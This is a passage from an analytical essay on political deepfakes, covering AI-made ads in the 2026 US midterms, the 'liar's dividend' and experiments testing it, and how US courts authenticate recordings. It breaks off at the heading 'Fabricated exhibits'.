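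A third fake appeared just as late in a campaign but was much easier to answer. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Connolly said it was false and won with 63% of the vote. She could disprove the fake simply by saying she was still running. The Slovak fake was more dangerous because Šimečka had to prove that a private conversation had never happened.

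Some of the fakes abroad had known sources. Geert Wilders apologised after the Dutch press revealed, also in October 2025, that two members of parliament from his party were behind a Facebook page that published AI-made images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans.

### The 2024 counts

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected to see many fakes. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections together. In the United States, the News Literacy Project, an education charity, collected nearly 1,000 false claims about the election and found that only about 6% involved generative AI. Cheap fakes, made without AI, were far more common, as Paris and Donovan had predicted.

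In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases that WIRED magazine had compiled. They judged that half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For the other half, they argued that a forger could have made something just as misleading without AI at little extra cost.

Much of the AI in 2024 politics was used openly. Golkar, an Indonesian party, posted a video in which an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024). Voters in India forwarded AI-made memes to their friends. In the United States, three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, according to the Social Science Research Council, and OpenAI suspended two of the chatbots.

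Like Deeptrace's 2019 count, these counts would have missed a forgery that passed as genuine. But journalists and rival campaigns had strong reasons to scrutinize any recording that could decide an election, so it seems unlikely that many important forgeries went undetected.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns held back from using AI in 2024 partly because they feared how the press and the public would react, but by 2026 many had stopped worrying. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) contains the first systematic count of their AI ads. The project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for ads that carried an AI notice and ads that news organisations or the tracking firm AdImpact had reported as using AI. Its coders then began to flag suspicious ads for the team to confirm. AdImpact estimated how much each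 ad's sponsor had spent on showing it on television or online.

The Wesleyan Media Project repeated the count in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and again in October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October figures, which cover ads in 34 states.

| Count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Republican or conservative share of ads | Ads with an AI notice |
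|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had found less than $50,000. The growth is real, but the table probably exaggerates it. In May, coders had only just begun to examine the ads themselves, so the first list relied on ads that carried a notice or had already made the news. Later, the coders could also find unlabelled ads that nobody had written about. Some of the fall in labelling, from 48% to 27%, may therefore come from better searching rather than more secretive campaigns. The project says even its latest totals are too low, because nobody can recognise every use of AI.

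The total also covers much more than deepfakes. According to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, while others used it to create a likeness of a candidate. Nobody has published how much went to each use, so it would be wrong to describe the $137 million as spending on fake recordings of opponents.

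A higher figure, $187 million, appeared after the election. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) credits it to a report by Loreben Tuquero for the journalism institute Poynter, but doesn't name who did the counting. The figure fits Wesleyan's series, since it would mean another $50 million in the last three weeks of the campaign, when spending in American elections is highest.

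Deck also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier counts. In October, about 42 of the 220 ads had non-Republican sponsors. For those 42 to make up only 10% of the total, the list would have had to grow to about 420 ads by election day, with every new ad Republican. The 90% is more likely to be a share of the money, since Republicans already accounted for 88% of that in October.

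Even $187 million is less than 2% of the cycle's total political ad spending, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, thinks Republicans used AI more because their voters view it more favourably and leaders such as President Trump promote it. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, points to Trump's own use of AI images, which made them seem normal. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican consultants were also more likely than Democratic ones to use AI daily.

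### The fakes of James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an ad in which a lifelike fake of Talarico read out real posts from his X account. A critic quoted in a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT argued that the ad was still deceptive because seeing a candidate read the words "lands differently".

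In June, the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity released six more ads. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, checked them against the record. One showed Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing the gender of "all your offspring", although he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for a group of armed men. Talarico had compared the border to a porch with a giant welcome mat, but he had added that the door should have a lock. The six ads appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times, but the number of people who saw them was smaller.

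The best-known fake came from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate. It shows Talarico at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis, announcing that God was nonbinary, and finally drawing in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal says the ad quotes Talarico's past remarks, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Both descriptions are fair, because the ad worked real remarks into a speech he never gave. A notice that AI had generated some of the video did not appear until 20 seconds in.

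Paxton's campaign seems to have needed little money to get the ad seen. According to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the race from 8 to 27 September, and Paxton's campaign paid for almost none. News coverage and sharing on social media probably brought the ad much of its audience, as they had for the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi.

Republicans also used the technology on each other. During the primary, Paxton's campaign ran an attack ad with a fake of Senator John Cornyn happily dancing. Tuquero notes that both parties used AI in the Texas primaries.

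These ads differ greatly from the last-minute attacks by hidden forgers that people feared in 2019. A candidate, a party committee and a registered nonprofit released the Texas fakes months before the vote, and most of the scenes were too absurd for a careful viewer to mistake for news footage. The sponsors did not need to hide, since ordinary attack ads already take an opponent's words out of context. AI let them show the opponent acting out the distortion.

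That makes these fakes less dangerous in one respect, since Talarico knew whom to blame and could respond immediately, but it also makes them harder to debunk. A fact-checker can prove that Connolly never withdrew, whereas the Genesis ad mixes true quotations, mockery and a false impression of what Talarico believes. A state law that covers only the last weeks of a campaign, like Texas's 30-day ban, misses most of this. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would already be done by then.

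### Did the ads change votes?

Talarico won, and Republicans lost badly in much of the country. The common reading of that result appears in the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

Talarico's victory is poor evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. A candidate can win even if an ad loses them thousands of votes. The same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion about the primary, where Paxton's campaign ran the fake of Cornyn and Paxton won. In both races the result depended on the candidates, the national mood and well over $100 million of other advertising.

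A better reason to doubt that AI ads changed many results is that political ads have little effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on 49 real ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). Seeing an ad shifted people's voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. AI ads accounted for less than 2% of the advertising budget, so unless they are several times as persuasive as ordinary ads, they can't have changed many results.

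Some people who make ads for a living think AI videos are persuasive. Strategists interviewed for The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* also praise them as quick and cheap, though consultants have an interest in saying that their products work. The experiments by Petrova, and by Clark and Lewandowsky, are more worrying evidence, because they suggest that an ad can hurt its target even when viewers know it is fake. Campaigns that use these videos also risk a backlash. In a poll for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But polls like this measure what people disapprove of, and voters have long disapproved of negative ads without punishing them much.

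To settle the question, a campaign or platform would have to show an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same script in others, then compare the votes. Streaming television makes this feasible because advertisers can choose which households see an ad. The results would still be little evidence of how a secret forgery like the Slovak recording affects votes, and no one could ethically test such a forgery on a real electorate.

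### Harm to public debate

A fake that changes no votes can still harm an election. It can mislead voters about what a candidate stands for, force the candidate to spend time answering it, or persuade people that trying to find out what is true is not worth the effort. Chesney and Citron predicted this kind of harm separately from swung elections, and the evidence on election outcomes does not show whether it has occurred.

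Experts have mostly warned about the last of these effects. One person NPR interviewed about 2024 described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people began to give up. Ridout expects some voters to decide they don't know what to believe and so won't believe anything. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School adds that people who see a lot of artificial media may care less whether something is true. Katie Sanders, editor-in-chief of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, made a similar point to The Texas Tribune (2026) in February.

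These are well-informed guesses about things researchers could measure. A survey could show the same voters real and fake clips before and after a campaign. If voters accepted fewer of the real clips afterward, and the drop was larger in states with many AI ads than in the 16 states where the Wesleyan project had found none by October, that would be good evidence that fakes wear down trust. The survey would also distinguish useful caution from cynicism, because cautious viewers reject more of the fakes, while cynical viewers reject the real clips too.

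False beliefs are easier to measure. Pollsters could ask Texans whether they think Talarico supports surgery for minors, and compare the answers of people who saw the Citizens for Sanity ads with those of similar people who did not. To gauge the harm to candidates, researchers could measure how much of their airtime and press coverage went to denying things they never said. Talarico used some of his to tell voters that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

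## When real recordings are dismissed as fake

Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage deepfakes give a politician who falsely denies a real recording. James Talarico could truthfully tell Texans that he had never given the speech in Ken Paxton's ad, but a politician who had given such a speech could say the same thing, and many voters would have trouble telling which denial was honest.

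*Deep Fakes* describes two ways deepfakes can help people deny what they really said or did. The accused can fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation, such as a video that puts them in another city at the time. Chesney and Citron considered this risky because an expert might expose the forgery, but more likely to work in disputes that reporters ignore and where the other side lacks the resources to show that the recording is false. The simpler way is to call the real recording a deepfake, which costs nothing and creates no forgery to expose.

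A simple denial becomes more believable as people learn about deepfakes. A campaign that shows people how convincing a fake can be makes them harder to fool, but it also gives anyone caught on tape a better excuse. Chesney and Citron wrote that this "liar's dividend" flows "in proportion to success in educating the public". Their article, which includes warnings to the public and educators, was part of that education.

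The claim that false denials of real recordings become more believable "in proportion" to public education about deepfakes is probably too strong, because the effect depends on what people learn. People who learn only that video can be faked have a reason to doubt every video, but those who learn to look for the original source, or for footage from a second camera, may reject more fakes and accept more real recordings.

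Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian leaders to gain the most. If evidence no longer settles what happened, people fall back on the voices they hear most often, and a powerful leader's is usually one of them. They thought "deep-fake news" could become what "fake news" was for Donald Trump, a phrase to use instead of answering an accusation. Supporters who already want to dismiss the evidence need only a respectable reason to do so. In 2017 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, responded to an Amnesty International report by saying that "you can forge anything these days".

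Leaders who still face elections and a free press seem most likely to benefit from dismissing real recordings as fake. A dictator who controls the news can often suppress a recording, so he has less need to explain it away. Doubt about recordings can also hurt a government, since its opponents can refuse to believe the ones it releases.

### How much a video tells its viewers

People trust video partly because faking it used to take so much time and money. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos will carry less information once they can be faked quickly and cheaply. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) gives his full argument, using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing how probable the event is.

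Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes, an analogy that Harris (2022) explains in detail in *Real Fakes*. Coral snakes are venomous and have brightly coloured bands. Some king snakes have very similar bands but no venom, so the bands are a weaker sign of danger where both live. In the same way, convincing fakes make a genuine video weaker evidence, even though nobody has altered it.

Some made-up numbers show how large the loss can be. A voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a senator took a bribe. If the senator did, a video showing it would appear 90% of the time. If the senator did not, a video that seemed to show it would still appear 1% of the time. The voter then sees such a video. With $E$ for the bribe and $V$ for the video, Bayes' theorem gives

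$$P(E \mid V) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose that fakes are so common that such a video would appear for 30% of innocent senators. Replacing 0.01 with 0.30 lowers the probability of guilt to about 0.43, so the same video now leaves the voter thinking the senator is probably innocent. Skyrms measures information as the logarithm of a ratio, here the probability of guilt after seeing the video divided by the probability before. In base 2, this falls from about 2.3 bits to 1.1, so the video gives the voter roughly half as much information about the bribe.

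The loss also depends on what the voter believed beforehand:

| Belief in the bribe before the video | After it, if 1% of innocent senators face such a video | After it, if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a supporter) | 83% | 14% |
| 20% (an undecided voter) | 96% | 43% |
| 60% (an opponent) | 99% | 82% |

The video brings all three voters close to agreement when fakes are rare, but when fakes are common, the supporter and the opponent end up 68 points apart, even though both reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs. Weak evidence can produce this kind of division without the biased thinking that Chesney and Citron blamed for it.

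However, 30% is an extreme assumption, since it means that almost one in three innocent senators would face a convincing fake of that particular crime. At 2%, the undecided voter would still be about 92% sure after watching the video. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) make a related objection to Fallis in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. They accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives (videos of things that never happened), but argue that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible. Their argument has some support in nature, where predators do well to avoid brightly banded snakes even where some are harmless.

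Harris asks which fakes count towards the percentage. Most of the deepfakes that Deeptrace counted in 2019 were pornographic, and these do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech. Harris also argues that fakes can do damage before any exist, as long as someone would probably make one. If a currency is very easy to counterfeit, a banknote's appearance is weak evidence that it is real, even if nobody has yet printed a false one. But few people would bother to forge a video of a politician uttering a platitude, so a video of one remains good evidence. Scandalous recordings, which people use to hold politicians to account, lose the most value as evidence.

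The liar's dividend depends on how common viewers believe fakes are, which may be far from the truth. A politician who calls a real video a deepfake is trying to raise the voter's estimate from 1% towards 30%. If the true figure is still 1%, a voter who ends up with 43% confidence in the video has wrongly discounted good evidence. A trusted source can lower the estimate. If a newspaper's checks stop nine out of ten fakes and let every real video through, the 30% falls to 3%, and the voter's confidence rises to 88%.

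### Recordings as a check on what people say

Regina Rini was less worried about single videos than about how honest people would be once recordings lost their authority. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's testimony. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings keep this testimony reliable in two ways.

Recordings can correct a false statement after somebody makes it, which Rini calls acute correction. Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until a tape showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment. After Fukuda denied it, the reporter released an audio recording. Fukuda then said he could not tell whether the voice was his because he only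 heard his own voice through his body. Few people believed him, and he had to resign.

In passive regulation, which Rini considers more important, people speak more carefully about public events because somebody might have recorded the events, even if nobody ever plays a tape. In May 2017 Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, and many observers took this as support for Comey, who had good reason to be truthful if he thought tapes might exist.

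Rini expects deepfakes to weaken both through a series of "backstop crises", public disputes over whether an important recording is real. If Nixon had blamed voice-cloning software for the tape, experts might have argued about it on television for weeks, and the public would probably have divided along party lines. After several such disputes, people might distrust recordings by reflex, and those who used to fear being caught might become less careful about the truth. A video would then be only as reliable as the person who made it, as a painting is.

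Rini argues that losing faith in video would be more disturbing than losing faith in photographs, because video grips people more. This answers the objection that people have known about doctored photographs for a century without losing their trust in one another. Machine learning also makes it easier for a forger to respond when a fake is challenged. People who doubt one recording look for another, and a forger who can make one fake can make two. In the example with the 30%, a second video from an independent camera would raise the voter's belief from 43% to 69%, but a second video from the same forger should not raise it at all.

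It is hard to know how much honesty depends on recordings. Rini suspects that people lie less than they did before recording devices became common, but offers no measurements. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan think a recording has always needed someone trustworthy to explain where it came from, which suggests that there may be less to lose. Rini also warned that within a few years of such crises, people might have little reason to trust a stranger's word. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* replies that the apocalypse people expected in 2018 has not come. That is partly fair, but Rini was describing a slow decline and wrote that the technology might need five or ten years to improve.

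### Testing whether denial works

The main test of the liar's dividend is Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), which reports five survey experiments run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Three experiments used only text. In the other two, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read its transcript.

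The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a response falsely claiming that the story was misinformation. The researchers wrote these claims themselves, modelling them on real politicians' statements, and told participants so afterwards. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

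The table shows how much support changed, relative to staying silent, in the two experiments that compared text with video. The changes are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. In political psychology, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Scandal shown as | What the denial stressed | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 |
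| Text | Opponents are to blame | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can tell what is true | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | Opponents are to blame | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, false denials helped the politician when the scandal was reported in text. Of those who read about the scandal and saw no response, 44% said they would not support the politician. A false denial cut this to between 32% and 34%, and it worked on the politician's own party, on independents and even on the other party. When the scandal was on video, false denials failed in three cases out of four.

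The original theory was about recordings, so it does not easily explain why the liar's dividend was largest where there was no recording at all. A politician does not need deepfakes to call a newspaper story false. In one of the experiments, with 2,996 people, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations. It also worked slightly better than a flat denial that did not mention misinformation, but that difference was small enough to be chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's dividend may be no larger than the one liars have always had.

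It is less clear why the lie works. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw one or the other of two denials. Three earlier experiments that compared denial with silence found no clear change in belief, perhaps because their questions were vaguer. The lie may also work simply because some people like a politician who fights back.

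The one denial that succeeded against video came in the later experiment. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and Chesney and Citron would have predicted a larger dividend as awareness grew. But the later experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and recruited its participants through a different company. Denying the video also meant making a bolder claim, that someone had made a deepfake, whereas denying the text only meant calling a story false.

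All five experiments ended in November 2022, before AI video tools were as good or as widely used as they are now, so the result for video may be out of date. The scandals were fairly minor, the politicians were out of office, and the denial came immediately after the accusation, which probably made it more effective than it would be in a real campaign. None of the experiments tested audio alone, which is easy to fake and is often how private conversations leak.

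Schiff and colleagues suggest that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" for video either. If viewers trust video too much to believe a politician who falsely calls a real recording fake, they may also doubt an honest politician who disowns a deepfake.

### Denials outside the laboratory

Politicians were calling real recordings fake before anyone used the word "deepfake". In January 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts confirmed they were authentic. That October, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said some pictures of police violence in Catalonia were fake.

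The most famous deepfake accusation concerned President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When the government released a video of his New Year's address, he looked stiff and strange, and some opponents said that the video was a deepfake and that he was dead. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the national radio station and attempted a coup that failed within hours. Bongo later reappeared in public and stayed in power until another coup in 2023. Rini concludes that the video was probably genuine.

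Rini writes that the accusation contributed to the coup attempt, as do Schiff and colleagues. It may have, but the soldiers gave a different reason in their broadcast. They complained that the address had reinforced doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern, which a genuine video could do. The case is also a poor example of the liar's dividend, because the people calling the video fake were not trying to escape blame for anything. It fits Rini's theory better, because the government released the recording to settle whether the president was alive and well, and it started a new argument.

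In April 2023, two audio clips leaked in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the clips were fabricated. The next month he lost the finance ministry in a reshuffle but stayed in the cabinet. Months after the leak, independent experts examined both clips at the request of the technology magazine Rest of World. They judged the second clip authentic, which made his denial at least partly false, but could not reach a firm conclusion about the first, which was short and of poor quality.

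Trump's denials were much easier to check. In December 2023 he accused the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, of using AI in an ad to make him look bad, but the clips of his stumbles came from real public appearances. In August 2024 he claimed Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, but thousands of people had been there, and other photographers and news cameras had recorded them. When reporters asked him in September 2025 about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, he said it was probably AI, although his staff had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

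Trump's 2024 election win does not show that his denials worked. Comparing recordings of public and private events is more useful. Trump's Detroit claim was immediately disproved because there was so much other footage. The Tamil Nadu recordings were harder to verify because there was no other footage or crowd of witnesses to check them against. Michal Šimečka faced the same difficulty in Slovakia when he had to show that a recording was fake. If the liar's dividend is large anywhere, it is probably for leaked audio of private conversations, but nobody has tested this properly.

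### Do warnings make people doubt everything?

Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios in September 2026 that he worries less about AI fooling people than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume that everything is fake until proven otherwise.

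Experiments give some support to Kreps. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, found that general warnings did not help people recognise manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think that whatever they had watched was fake, even when it was real. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else, about the same as if they had chosen one video at random. The rest selected at least one genuine video. The second experiment is weaker evidence of blanket distrust, because the warning was true and participants had to select something.

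Warnings about false text have a similar drawback. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues studied how 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong responded to fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three made people less likely to believe false claims, but also true ones. Even a small drop in belief in true material matters when most of what people see is real. If 95 of every 100 clips are genuine, a warning that makes people reject 2% more of the genuine ones and 20% more of the fakes causes about two additional wrong rejections for every additional correct one.

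Distrust also appears outside experiments, though its extent is harder to judge. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) analyzes 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 about deepfakes and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Much of the misinformation in these tweets consisted of people calling real footage a deepfake. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes, much as Bongo's opponents had believed about him. But the researchers selected tweets that discussed deepfakes, so the sample can't show how often ordinary viewers doubt real footage.

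People may often dismiss a recording without claiming that it was made with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, includes comments on a tweet that shared a recording which local fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated. Commenters generally distrusted the tweet, but only 10.3% of the comments raised the use of AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% expressed support for the person in the recording. Some people accepted the recording but rejected the story that came with it. Commenters are not typical of all viewers, and Sudan is in a civil war. Still, they mostly reached the right answer for political reasons, and the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real recording that hurt their own side.

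A single denial does not seem to damage trust in general. Schiff and colleagues found no clear drop in trust in the media when politicians falsely called a story misinformation instead of staying silent. But trust was already very low, between 23% and 33% in the groups that saw no response, so it had little room to fall. The experiments also could not test the effect of hearing such claims for years.

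The most direct remedy is to fact-check the denial. In one of the text experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check after a false claim of misinformation erased the politician's gain, which had been only 0.08 standard deviations. Publishing the recording should also help, because denials did so badly against video. For leaked audio, journalists need quick access to forensic experts. For future recordings, provenance data could show that a file came from a real device. Litigants sometimes make the same denial, but a judge can demand evidence from them, whereas politicians can usually avoid a journalist's demands by ending the interview.

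Education about deepfakes might do less harm if it also warned people that real recordings can be falsely dismissed as fake. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), a Brookings Institution commentary by Schiff and colleagues, gives both warnings in its title. A voter who has heard both has reason to be suspicious of the denial as well as the video. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes tested a related idea on 3,919 Americans in *Media Literacy Tips Promoting Reliable News Improve Discernment and Enhance Trust in Traditional Media* (2024). Tips on recognising reliable news helped people tell true stories from false ones about as well as tips that encouraged scepticism, and they made people more willing to accept the true ones. Nobody has shown that such tips work equally well for video, but they are a better model for a public campaign than a deepfake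 of a president telling people not to believe what they see.

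## Recordings as evidence in court

In the United States, a party must authenticate a recording before a jury can see it, which means showing the judge that the recording is what the party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test in federal courts, and most states have a very similar rule. The test is easy to pass, and lawyers disagree about whether deepfakes have made it too easy.

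### How a judge admits a recording

Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence to "support a finding" that a recording is genuine. The judge must believe that a reasonable jury could find it genuine, even if the judge is not convinced.

To authenticate a video of a fight in a car park, a bystander could testify that it shows what happened. If nobody saw the fight, an employee could explain how the security camera works and why its footage is accurate. Other methods, according to National Law Review, include comparing an item with an authenticated one or pointing out its distinctive characteristics. Under Rule 902, some items, including newspapers and certified computer records, don't need a witness to authenticate them.

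The judge's ruling does not settle whether the recording is real. The other side can still tell the jury that it is fake, cross-examine the witness and call experts, so in theory the jury can catch a forgery that the judge let through. *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) explains that a judge may admit a deepfake under the mild standard, and that jurors may then believe it because they find it just as hard to spot. Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham, drafts proposals for the committee, a panel of judges and lawyers that recommends changes to the federal rules of evidence.

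### Photographs, video and experts

Nineteenth-century American judges mostly treated a photograph like a map or a sketch, as an illustration of testimony from a witness who had seen the scene and could say the picture was accurate. Courts began widely accepting footage without such a witness in the 1970s, as banks and shops installed surveillance cameras. Lawyers call this the "silent witness" theory, although somebody still has to vouch for the system.

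Someone usually also has to explain what the footage shows. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. At the officers' trial the next year, a defence expert went through the video frame by frame and presented the blows as responses to King's movements. The defence did not need to call the video fake. The jury acquitted the four officers of every charge but one, on which it could not agree.

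Britt Paris and Joan Donovan argue in *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* that experts gain power by explaining recordings, and the King trial fits their argument. If every disputed video needed a forensic analyst, a litigant who could not afford one might lose even with a genuine video.

### Early fears and proposals

Delfino (2025) cites Marie-Helen Maras and Alex Alexandrou's *Determining Authenticity of Video Evidence* (2019) and a 2021 article by Agnieszka McPeak for the view that witnesses and metadata (information in a file about when and how it was made) are unlikely to expose a sophisticated fake. A witness may honestly recognise the room and the voices in a video of something that never happened.

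Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford thought courts could handle deepfakes under the existing rules. In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020), she noted that courts had long dealt with forgeries, and she worried more about side effects. Trials would cost more if both sides had to hire experts to argue about authenticity. Jurors who had heard about deepfakes might want proof that an ordinary video was real, and lawyers might encourage them by calling genuine evidence fake without grounds.

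Rebecca Delfino, who had written in 2019 about making pornographic deepfakes a crime, proposed in *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023) that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic and should instruct the jury to accept the ruling. She has since revised the proposal in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*. The proposal would make baseless claims of fakery less useful, because lawyers could no longer make them to the jury, but the jury could not correct a judge who was too trusting.

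Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, suggested a different test in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (2025). They separate material that everyone agrees came from AI from material that one side presents as real and the other calls a deepfake. For disputed material, once the challenger made a good enough case that the item was fake, the judge would admit it only if its value as proof outweighed the harm to the challenger.

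In November 2024 the advisory committee reported that federal courts had handled forged evidence adequately for years, which "cautions against a special rule on deepfakes", according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Courts already expected some proof from litigants who said that someone had hacked a social media account.

### The deepfake defence

Courts heard claims that real recordings were fake before any well-known fake came before them. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in California while on Autopilot. His family sued Tesla and wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about a recorded statement from 2016 that two Tesla models could already drive "with greater safety than a person".

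Tesla's lawyers said that Musk could not recall making the recorded comments, as The Daily Beast reported, and that he was the subject of many deepfakes. Tesla therefore could neither admit nor deny the authenticity of statements he appeared to have made over nearly ten years, according to a filing quoted in Boing Boing's *Judge deeply troubled by Tesla's claim Elon isn't liable for things he* (2023). It did not say that the recording was fake. Gizmodo noted that the video had been on YouTube for more than six years, since before the word "deepfake" appeared.

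Tesla argued that recordings of Elon Musk touting Autopilot's safety could be deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). She ordered Musk to answer questions for three hours (Fortune, *Elon Musk lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could*, 2023). Tesla settled with the family in 2024, before a jury could hear the case.

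Two men accused over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also challenged video evidence without success. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, the first defendant to stand trial, suggested that some of it could be a deepfake, but the jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts. Joshua Doolin's lawyers raised similar doubts about online video, and the court convicted him too. Fakery was hard to claim in these cases because so many cameras had recorded the riot.

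In *The Deepfake Defense* (2024), Delfino argued that existing penalties were too weak to stop lawyers from dishonestly claiming that recordings are fake. Judges have some means of controlling such claims, and Furman (2026) gives two examples in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because the defendant had not linked it to any message in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

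A claim that a recording was altered can be expensive to answer even when it has no merit. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing over a struggle with security staff at a Las Vegas casino claimed that someone had inserted speech into the footage, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The police and the casino's owner responded with sworn statements and a forensic analyst's report, and the court reviewed the footage itself before rejecting the claim. Capra describes the case in a memo in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Pfefferkorn's worry about cost was reasonable, though one case can't show how often this happens.

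### Fabricated exhibits

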